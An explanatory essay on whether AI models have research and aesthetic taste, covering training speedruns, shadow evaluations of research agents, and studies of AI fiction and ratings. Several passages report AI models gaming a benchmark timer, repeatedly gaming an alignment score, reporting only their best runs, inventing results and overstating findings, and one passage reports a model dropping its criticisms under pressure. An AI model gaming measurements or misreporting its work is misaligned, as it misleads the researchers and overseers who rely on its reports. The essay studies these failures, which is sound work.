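Fable 5's main idea was to train on shrunken images first and full-size ones later, so that the early steps take much less compute. People had long done this with larger photographs, but no published entry in this contest had. Opus 4.8 listed the same idea among its candidates but never tried it, because it mistook an existing solution for one that already worked that way.

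Fable 5 also found ways to lower the measured time without making training faster. It moved preparatory work to before the timer started, resubmitted equivalent programs to try to get a faster machine, and left the processor idle for 60 seconds so that it would be cooler when timing began. The timer recorded an improvement of 22%, but after people removed such tricks, the best run was only 7.6% faster than the record. The other two models also gamed the timer, though less often. In several runs, Fable 5 turned to these tricks after it had declared its work finished and the software had prompted it to keep improving the score. It called only its other speedups "genuine", so it could apparently tell the two kinds apart.

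In *TasteVal*, by contrast, an audit found no cheating in the official submissions of the strongest models. Jaffe and Sherburn had designed the instructions and tasks to make cheating difficult. They also read 16 of Fable 5.1's runs and found that in about half of them the model discussed how a grader might interpret the rules, usually settling on the stricter reading. Good conduct under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model would behave when nobody seems to be checking.

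The tricks lowered the contest's measured time, so a search guided only by the timer would not have ruled them out. A person with good judgement about the contest's purpose would have rejected them, even knowing that they worked.

### Part of judgement or a different skill

Choosing experiments requires judgement even when the score is given, because the Researcher commits its hours before it knows the results. Similarly, a gardener entering a show with published rules has to predict which ten of her thirty seedlings will best meet them. The choice of experiments is one of the tactical decisions that *TastyBench* distinguished from the strategic choice of a problem.

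If this judgement is prediction, good Researchers should be able to foresee results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by giving models the description of each of 1,173 experiments from the *TasteVal* runs, along with the results before it, and asking them to predict its score. They divided each error by the usual change from one experiment to the next, so if scores in a run had been changing by 0.02, a prediction that was wrong by 0.01 had an error of 0.5. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training makes an average below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

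The average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier has risen steeply. The two scales are too different to compare directly, and predicting scores is only part of what a Researcher needs. An experiment is not worth running if anyone could predict its result exactly. Useful experiments have uncertain results that would change the plan, and a model can learn to recognise them without being able to predict the score.

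Skill at choosing experiments efficiently seems to grow with general ability. Across the leading models, the compute multiplier closely follows Epoch AI's index of general capability, as we would expect if the identity thesis were true, though any two quantities that rise over time will look related. Judgement about which problem to work on may not improve in the same way. Opus 5 was about level with the best experts in *TasteVal*, but it did no better than chance when Baig and colleagues asked it to predict which safety proposals researchers would prefer. The labels in that second test record opinions, so the contrast could partly reflect differences between the tests. Even so, a high compute multiplier is not evidence that a model can choose its own problem.

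## Open-ended research projects

In *TasteVal* and the speedruns, a model could usually check whether its last experiment had brought it closer to the goal. A researcher with an open question has no such measure and must also decide what would count as an answer. In the summer of 2026, a Princeton-led group gave AI agents two open questions, then asked people who had worked on those questions for months to grade the results.

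In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call *shadow evaluation*. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings or remember them from training. The original paper's authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

### The two questions

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerned *personas*, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. Its research question was whether a persona can be treated as a position in a space of traits and moved by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method for shifting chosen traits, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test of whether a shift also affects behaviour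 the training did not target.

The second project, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a network that reads labelled table rows in its context and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. If the new rows differ from the labelled ones, its accuracy can fall without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, for example in scale. The alarm couldn't use the correct labels of the new rows, and it had to exploit something specific to this type of network.

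The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising route, and helped set budgets large enough for a substantial answer. Each agent had a Linux machine, access to the open web, $3,000 to spend on its language model and separate credit for graphics processors. It had 120 hours, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended by a day. The model was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and start helper agents. Apart from granting the extension, people intervened only to fix a software bug and to ask for a more readable final draft.

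### The authors' verdicts

David Africa reviewed the personas paper and Viet Nguyen the TabPFN paper. Both rejected what they read.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Africa called the choice of experiments "bizarre". Nguyen mainly objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the network without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. The agent had also built an alarm that used only the network's predictions. The alarm beat two published methods on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5.

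The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. So the agents could propose reasonable directions, at least for these two questions, but their problems began when the first results came in.

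### Ideas dropped on weak evidence

The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some encouraging results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had hoped to show that changing a trait would carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped this claim when an early test found no effect. It then used its compute to show that the negative result held for larger models and another model family.

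The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It never looked for a seventh, and instead argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist. Its early experiments used real tables with shifts it had created artificially.

Failing a small test is a poor reason to drop an idea. For illustration, suppose that 30% of an agent's ideas would work, that a quick test detects a working idea 40% of the time, and that 5% of the useless ideas pass it by luck. An idea that fails the test still has a 21% chance of working. If six independent ideas all fail, the chance that at least one would have worked is about 76%. A larger test that detects 90% of working ideas would cut that chance to 23%. The agents could have afforded larger tests, since the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents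 with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

After seeing agents commit too early in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues required 48 hours of exploration before any writing. A helper agent could waive the rule by rating the exploration as sufficient. One agent later declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human records how long research takes and don't allow for their own speed.

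### Criticism answered with caveats

During the runs, each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also found many of the faults that the experts found later. For instance, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that TabPFN's internals were useless. Nguyen raised almost exactly the same objection.

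The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Africa wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The personas agent did sometimes act on criticism. After receiving a score of 3 out of 10, it ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned its main claim. It used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, and reported that this had failed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had misrepresented its data to get a better result. But the agent tried the new method only on the last day, when it had no time left to develop it.

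Recognising a bad paper is easier than knowing which experiment would rescue it. The AI reviewer evaluated finished drafts, but the agents needed a value function to estimate which unfinished directions were promising. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive rapid progress by supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. They can't yet tell whether their reviewer is reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

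### A second model and the limits of two cases

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, in case OpenClaw had held the first model back. The new agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when little was left. It found a dataset with a naturally occurring shift, which was an improvement, but it too ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

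Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. The survey's median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", and an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. An agent with a 75% success rate would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The marks and logs strengthen the case, because the marks were far from borderline and all the runs went wrong in similar ways. However, interpreting the logs takes judgement, and the core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges.

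The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Blind review would have removed that bias but added a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The original authors had spent far longer on their papers, so the comparison does not show how a human expert would have done in six days.

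Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, whose abilities at AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though the tasks were not necessarily open research questions.

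### Agents that choose their own topics

Earlier systems often failed before anyone could assess their judgement. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with a team of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents fell back on defaults from their training data and lost track of earlier work. The shadow evaluations show better engineering than those attempts, which is partly why poor choices stand out more.

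A much larger experiment gave agents more freedom over what to study. From August to November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies on the preprint platform alphaXiv, reviewed one another's work and ran a journal. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the results in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). People set the broad directions and budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses and experiments, often picking familiar topics or small variations on existing tests.

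Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without being told which were which. They gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the human papers 7.00. The human papers scored higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04). The agents' lead in rigour is hard to reconcile with Africa's and Nguyen's reviews. AI judges may reward thorough checking without detecting that the experiment was a poor choice, much as the lenient review tool rated favourably drafts that the experts would have rejected. The small human lead in novelty is just as uncertain, since it comes from the same judges.

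### Recreating a method

In a task with a clearer target, Epoch AI gave agents 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the *TasteVal* allowance, to recreate a training method they had not seen. By secondary accounts, the agents achieved at most about 35% of the human method's gains. Epoch reportedly found that the agents' write-ups overstated their results, and voided one result because the agent had selected the best of several runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 article by David Owen and Lynette Bye for Epoch AI, answers "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" in its subtitle.

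The voided result involves a simple statistical mistake. If someone trains a network ten times with the same method, the best run will on average look 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one, even though the method hasn't improved. The arithmetic is the same as for a perfect judge choosing from ten ideas. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah's team caught two other research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, running an experiment repeatedly and reporting only the best outcome. The agents also invented results when experiments went badly.

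Such errors undermine a research agent's judgement as well as its honesty, because an agent that mistakes a lucky run for a better method will base its next experiments on that method. A shortfall of 65% is harder to interpret, since the agents may never have thought of the central idea, or may have thought of it but dropped it or implemented it poorly.

Agents have done far better where they could measure progress at every step. In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one in the shadow evaluations, worked on how to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. Each copy got a deliberately vague starting direction and devised its own hypotheses and experiments. Methods were scored by the fraction they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an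 alignment task* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days.

The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they did not have to foresee which direction would work. They also repeatedly tried to game the score, and Anthropic found that only a very strict limit of around ten submissions prevented this. The winning method did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. A researcher who cared about production models might have questioned early on whether results from the small test models would carry over, but the scoring gave the agents no incentive to do so.

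### Failures of judgement or of long tasks

The shadow evaluations lasted days, so the agents may have failed because they can't manage long tasks. Some of their failures fit this explanation. They acknowledged rules and later ignored them, and both papers ran over the nine-page limit, perhaps because instructions got lost when the agents compressed their context. On internal research tasks, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates success rates of 46% for work that takes people two to four hours and 35% for four to eight.

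But length alone does not make a task too hard for a model. On a programming benchmark called MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish a task that its designers think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks (Clark, 2026). Lost context did not obviously ruin the two research projects either. The OpenClaw bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times, with some loss of context each time, yet Kirgis and colleagues saw no matching difference in quality. The most damaging decisions also came early, between the fifth hour and the fourteenth.

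Agents may also be weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. Kirgis and colleagues cite its finding that leading models did not improve over 30 attempts, even with a scratchpad for recording lessons. Agents did learn from earlier attempts on *EdgeBench*, where the judge could identify the weak part of a solution, whereas losing a game does not show which part of the play was weak. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations did identify weak parts, but they mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

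Kirgis's co-authors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others a tendency to hold on to an early belief. The question might seem pointless under Pan and colleagues' definition of taste, because if judgement is the prediction of distant outcomes, then choosing badly at the start of a six-day project is a failure both of judgement and at a long task.

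The definition does separate judgement from the ability to handle a long task, though, because it fixes the history *h* and the two directions before the agent chooses. An agent that picks the worse direction from a clear summary of the evidence has poor judgement. If it picks the better one from the summary but not in the middle of a long run, it has trouble keeping track of the evidence. Forgetting a page limit is a failure at a long task and has little to do with predicting outcomes.

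Someone could apply this test to the personas run, whose paper is now public. They would summarise the state of the project after five hours and ask a fresh copy of the same model whether to commit to the first method or try the other two. They would then carry out both plans to see which was better. Without a test like this, a defender of the identity thesis could blame length for any failure that a critic blamed on judgement.

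### Whether taste requires control

The LessWrong essay *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* predates the shadow evaluations, but it offers an explanation for results like these. It begins with a forecast that turned out wrong. Some people had expected reinforcement learning to stall on longer tasks, because one reward at the end carries little information about which of many steps earned it. Yet the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from such rewards to reason over some ten thousand tokens. The essay concludes that length was standing in for other difficulties, and argues as follows:

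1. A learner needs an internal evaluator for its unfinished attempts. Feedback from outside can be noisy and incomplete, since it only has to keep this evaluator roughly right.
2. The learner improves its evaluator by exploring. In a new field it has to explore with new abstract concepts, and it finds out only afterwards whether they were useful.
3. Training strengthens only those parts of a network that helped produce the rewarded behaviour. A model that has never chosen a direction therefore gets no practice in choosing one.
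4. Taste means judging whether long, uncertain projects will succeed, so a learner acquires it by choosing projects and seeing them through. A child who picks her own science project learns what is worth attempting, but a child who is handed one learns only how to carry it out.
5. In *pretraining*, the first and longest phase of training, a model predicts text and has no influence on what it reads next. By the time later training lets it act, its network has settled into a form suited to prediction. Further training can refine that form but can't easily replace it, so pretraining sets a ceiling on taste.

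The shadow evaluations fit the argument fairly well. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, which a model can learn to form by reading papers. They were poor at changing course, which a model can't practise by reading. But published papers also leave out most of the dead ends, so the models may have lacked the right records to read. If so, good records of other people's projects would help, whereas the essay's argument implies they would help very little.

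Several earlier results suggest that records are enough for some kinds of judgement. Pan and colleagues' student model chose better on new tasks after learning from a teacher's reasoning about recorded forks. Gong and colleagues' models learned to predict a journal's rank from labelled examples alone. By the essay's standard, agreeing with editors is arguably not taste of the highest kind, which must be able to reject what a field regards as settled. Pan and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because they measured how the work turned out.

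In a cleaner case, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network reached grandmaster level at blitz without ever choosing a move during training. However, its training data had the unusual advantage of including an engine's evaluations of moves that nobody had played. Records of research almost never include the results of projects that nobody carried out. Control over exploration may matter mainly because it lets a learner find out what the alternatives would have led to. If so, step 3 of the argument is too strong, since a complete enough record could provide the same information.

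In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned more from self-play than it would have from imitating experts, but self-play also left KataGo with a blind spot for rings of stones. Training on positions from attacks that exploited this blind spot reduced it. A researcher who pursues only her own ideas could develop similar blind spots.

The claim that there is a ceiling is the least secure step in the argument. The essay reports that models develop new internal mechanisms after pretraining, including one for recognising text that they wrote themselves. The essay takes this as a sign of how much control matters, but the finding also suggests that later training can build things that pretraining did not. Because the essay doesn't say how high the ceiling is, rising scores on tests such as *TasteVal* can't refute the claim.

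The kitten experiment suggests a direct test. Two copies of one model would train on the same research projects. The first would choose the directions, while the second, like the kitten in the gondola, would train on a full record of the first copy's choices and results. Both would then choose directions for new projects. If the first copy chose much better, that would support the essay, and if they did about equally well, records would be a good substitute for control. The experiment would be expensive with projects like those in the shadow evaluations, which cost about $1,200 each for the language model alone. Ten thousand of them would cost about $12 million, and each would provide only one verdict.

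## Fiction and design

If judgement is the prediction of distant outcomes, fiction and design are hard cases because it's unclear which outcome a good judge is predicting. A research project eventually produces results, even if they take years, but a novel produces only reactions. Some readers enjoy it and others give up, critics argue about it, and readers a century later may reverse the verdict, but no experiment can show that the people who disliked it were wrong.

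### Hume, Kant and Bourdieu

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) comes closest to the identity thesis. Hume thought beauty lies in the reader's feelings, but that some readers are better judges than others because they have practice, have compared many works, notice fine details, and set their prejudices aside. He took their joint verdict as the standard of taste. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which one man tastes a hint of leather in a barrel of wine and another tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

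No physical evidence can prove a critic right about a novel, so Hume treated lasting appeal as evidence of quality. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and he still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. If Hume is right, a model could learn taste from practised critics or from the list of books that people still read after centuries. That list is short, though, and includes no recent books. Hume also accepted that equally good critics can disagree because of temperament without either being wrong.

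Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790) is less encouraging. As Brief's *On taste* explains, Kant thought that calling something beautiful, unlike saying that you like anchovies, expresses a feeling and also claims that everyone else should share it. He denied that any rule or vote could prove a judgement of taste. His example is a young poet who thinks his poem is beautiful and should not give way merely because his friends and the public disagree, though practice may later change his mind. So examples can train taste, but a model's prediction of how people will vote, however accurate, is not a judgement of taste in Kant's sense.

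The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu treated taste as a marker of social position. His book *Distinction* (1979) draws on a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s, in which musical preferences followed education and class. Manual workers tended to choose *The Blue Danube*, and university teachers *The Well-Tempered Clavier*. A model could easily learn such patterns. But if Bourdieu is right, books last partly because the people who ran schools and universities preferred them, so a model trained on long-run reception would partly learn those people's taste.

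If status matters that much, telling readers who wrote a story should change their opinion of it. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested this with two short stories and about 250 readers. Average ratings were 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 with no label, but these differences could be due to chance. With groups of this size, the experiment would have missed a real difference of 0.4 about half the time. It also tested only one kind of status, human or AI authorship, while Bourdieu was mainly interested in class.

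### Imitating prize-winning authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on whether models can write as well as trained people. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers had 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of what should happen.

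The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same material in a prompt. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. In some trials they chose the better-written passage. In others they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to its style. The writers never judged their own work. The table gives the odds ratios (above 1 means readers favoured the AI) and the share of trials in which readers chose the AI passage.

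| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Expert writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, those odds are 74/26 (2.85) and 26/74 (0.35), so the ratio is about 8. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the other percentages follow from the same arithmetic. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned models' writing was therefore modest, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 63% for how often they chose it.

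The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, as Hume would have expected. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement about quality was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while the general readers' was 0.08 and 0.12. (Anthropic estimated 77% agreement on research proposals, which would be about 0.54 on this scale.) But as Bourdieu would explain it, people who have attended similar writing programmes might agree because they learned the same conventions.

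### Context against weights

The experiment is evidence against the context thesis, at least for models from 2024. The models lost to people in nearly three-quarters of the experts' comparisons when they had 20 excerpts and a description of the style in their context. GPT-4o won most of the experts' comparisons after it was trained on the complete works.

However, the fine-tuned models had far more text to learn from. Nobody tried putting an author's complete works in the prompt. The median cost of $81 per author would have paid for about three million tokens of training, which suggests that many authors' books would not have fit in even a million-token context. The shorter bodies of work might have fit, so someone could use them for a fairer comparison.

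Fine-tuning may also have helped by removing a chatbot's habits. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was and how much experts disliked it. Afterwards it accounted for almost none. Having more of an author's text did not improve the imitations, which makes sense if a moderate amount is enough to break the habits. But dropping clichés is unlikely to explain the models' rise from 29% to 74% on closeness to a particular author's style, so they probably learned something about the authors too.

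A model could also do well by copying. *StoryScope* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on literature makes models reproduce passages from memory. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for this and found no copied passages.

The task left out much of what novelists do. The outline supplied the events, nobody had to sustain a plot, and imitating a style well does not, by definition, create a new one. The results therefore concern the "valuable" part of creativity more than the "new" part.

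*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study, reports that after the expert writers learned they had preferred AI passages, many placed more value on the writing process and the author's intention, and less on the quality of the text. Most writers had never needed to decide whether they valued the text or the person behind it, because the two had always come together, so this change was not necessarily an excuse for the result.

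### Why AI stories resemble one another

One good passage shows little about how varied a model's work is. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with four human stories for each, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. They then compared the stories by judging which of two had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. Automated judges made most of the comparisons, and the main one agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

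When a human wrote the reference story, the judge picked another human-written story over a model's as more similar only 31% of the time. When a model wrote the reference and the choice included a second story by the same model, the judge picked that story 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. Telling models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to help.

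A person's story usually has more in common with a machine's than with another person's. This would happen if machines wrote something close to the average human story. Suppose each story is a point on a map, with the human stories scattered around a centre. The squared distance between two human stories is, on average, twice the squared distance from either one to the centre, so a story written at the centre is usually closer to any human story than another human story is. Thennal D K and Hatzel describe leading models as converging on such a "mean" narrative.

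The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human stories came from many people and a single novelist also returns to favourite plots. But models from different companies wrote similar stories too. The judge found a model's story closer to a human story than to another model's only 9% to 17% of the time. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that popular Chinese models also produced similar plots when they continued novels.

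Search is also less useful when a model's ideas are similar. The earlier calculation about choosing the best of *N* ideas assumed that the ideas were independent. If a model writes a hundred versions of one story, even an excellent editor has little to choose from.

Better context can make AI fiction more varied. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), models wrote opening chapters aimed at the style of prize-nominated novels. Giving them a different author biography for each chapter reduced the average similarity between chapters from 0.682 to 0.580, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. By the same measure, AI texts were on average more varied within a genre than human ones. This conflicts with the Reddit result, perhaps because one test compared plots and the other compared whole texts. More variety also doesn't necessarily mean better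 writing, since random text would be varied too.

### How ratings favour the inoffensive

Companies usually train a model's taste with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model trained on their choices supplies the rewards.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which tianpan.co (2026) describes in a post on measuring subjective quality. It gives each output a strength, *s*, and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

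1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 0.69 gives two chances in three.

Suppose a third of raters prefer ornate prose, a third prefer spare prose and a third prefer comic prose, and all of them rank a competent, bland passage second. The bland passage wins two-thirds of the votes against the ornate one, because only the raters who prefer ornate prose vote against it. It beats the spare and comic passages by the same margin. The ornate, spare and comic passages tie with one another if raters with no favourite in a pair split evenly. The bland passage therefore scores 0.69 higher than each of the others, and a model trained to maximise the score will always write bland prose, even though it is no rater's first choice.

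Averaging would do no harm if the raters had the same taste and only made independent mistakes. The low agreement among Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers could come from different tastes or from independent mistakes, and the average score would look the same either way.

Ratings can make prose showy as well as bland. In Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses stories by the model DeepSeek-R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. The stories are full of "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress a reader for half a second. In one, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards. Alexander suspects that raters with little training rewarded such phrases during reinforcement learning. He defines bad taste as the overuse of easy effects that work on almost everyone at first but irritate people who have seen them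 often.

On the identity thesis, taste in fiction is partly a forecast of what will still work after long exposure. A rater who sees one passage responds to the first shattered jar, while an experienced editor can predict how a reader will feel about the twentieth. Companies could test this by having people rate a model's stories after reading fifty of them. Taste also involves more than this forecast, since a story can avoid every effect that readers tire of and still be dull.

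### What Douglas and Bricken said

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Patel asked Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken how models could produce less *slop*, the generic material people associate with AI. Douglas said that training depends on good work being easier to recognise than to produce. It is easy to see that a program has created a million unnecessary files, but hard to say whether a piece of art is wonderful. As a rule of thumb, he said that a model can probably apply any marking scheme an ordinary person could, but that criteria requiring expertise and taste are harder.

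Douglas credited human feedback with giving models some taste. He mentioned a friend at an AI company who had tried to teach models to write and had struggled to hire writers who didn't reward slop. The friend had some success after reducing the number of raters. Douglas thought a model was more likely to do Nobel-winning science than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more of the steps in science can be checked. Bricken was more optimistic about books. He knew of at least two people who had used language models to write long ones, and he attributed their results to skilful prompting.

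There is now some evidence that expert ratings can produce a usable evaluator. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) compared stories from a new writing system with those from an ordinary language model. A scoring model trained on experts' preferences gave the new system's story the higher score in 72 of 100 pairs. Three professional writers read 30 of the pairs and favoured the new system in 73% of their judgements. The overall rates are close, but they don't show whether the scoring model and the writers agreed on individual pairs, or what would happen if another model trained against those scores for a long time.

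### Buying expert ratings

Taste Labs, a start-up that raised $18.5 million in 2026, sells designers' judgement to AI companies. Its founder described the method in a talk, *Ending AI Slop* (Castello Branco, 2026). The company breaks design into parts and automates the parts that a program can check. For example, to test whether a new web page suits a brand, it lists the brand's colours, typefaces, spacing and motion, then scores the page on how it uses them. A page can score well even if it is quite unlike the brand's existing pages.

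This makes the problem easier because the brand's designers have already decided what counts as good design. A model that passes has learned to apply their judgement, but it has not shown that it could set such a standard itself.

Style and creativity are hard to check this way, so Taste Labs collects ratings from what it says are over a thousand experts. Castello Branco says that when two designers disagree about whether text is aligned, one of them has probably made a mistake, but the company treats disagreements about style as useful data about what different people like. She proposes recording a "preference vector" for each person, so that training can preserve these differences instead of averaging them.

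In *Kill the Slop*, Catanzaro (2026) announced her firm's investment in Taste Labs, so she has a stake in the company's success. She reports that several AI companies added large amounts of feedback from general users, and that their models then did worse on experts' evaluations. Taste Labs chooses its raters by starting with people it considers to have strong judgement and letting them nominate others. This is a reasonable way to find practised critics if Hume is right, but if Bourdieu is right it reproduces one social circle.

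Newmoney reports that the company already has revenue of tens of millions of dollars. In Exame's *Com US$ 18,5 mi, startup brasileira quer ensinar bom gosto a IAs* (2026), Marcelo Afonseca, a member of the founding team, says it works with the leading laboratories but doesn't name them. Sales show that laboratories want such data, but don't show that the data improve a model's taste. Castello Branco acknowledged in her talk that the company often doesn't learn which data affected a laboratory's model.

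### Taste as consistent rejection

The Algorithmic Bridge argues that good taste consists mainly in what a person rejects. Tolstoy reread Shakespeare's best plays many times and disliked them more each time. Virginia Woolf revered Shakespeare but despised Joyce's *Ulysses*, which Vladimir Nabokov called the century's greatest prose. They disagreed about almost everything, but each held to their own verdicts. A product for hundreds of millions of people can't do the same, because it would insult its customers. Claude Fable 5.2 listed five flaws in a draft the essayist showed it, then withdrew them all when he objected.

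The essay's argument is about business, and it says outright that AI is not inherently incapable of taste. One reader replied that the essay had in effect explained how to give a model taste, which is to let it have opinions. A company could also keep the judge separate from the chatbot. Users can't flatter or wear down a reward model that only gives passages a numerical score. An evaluator routinely rejects work in any search, since choosing the best of a hundred drafts means rejecting the other ninety-nine.

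Giving way isn't always a fault. The essay's author says the five flaws didn't survive scrutiny, and if so, withdrawing them was correct. A useful test would challenge a model's verdicts sometimes with a good reason and sometimes with mere insistence. A model with stable taste should change its mind far more often when given a good reason. Stability alone doesn't show good judgement, though, since a critic who condemned every book with a blue cover would also be consistent.

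### What people mean by the word

Nguyen thinks that the technology industry misunderstands taste. *Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026) describes executives who expect AI to write novels and prove theorems but treat taste as a private gift that will keep them irreplaceable. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already contain judgements of taste, because their training includes literary criticism and people's ratings of answers.

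Her historical example also supports the view that taste can be learned. In 1835 the politician William Ewart warned Parliament that French manufacturers were beating British ones because they had better taste. The inquiry that followed led to public design schools and museums such as the V&A. Victorians argued about how to teach taste, but they agreed that people could learn it. Nguyen's memories of a start-up fit Bourdieu's account better. Colleagues there trusted the senior designers, who wore Issey Miyake, for their taste as much as for their work.

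In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste*, Alexander argues that debates about taste mix up at least eight things: immediate pleasure, novelty, a trained sense of composition, a work's place in a longer conversation, the knowledge needed to understand it, fashion, political message and the power to change a person. Each needs different evidence. Strangers can rate pleasure after one look, but judging novelty requires knowing what came before, and fashion may reverse within a decade.

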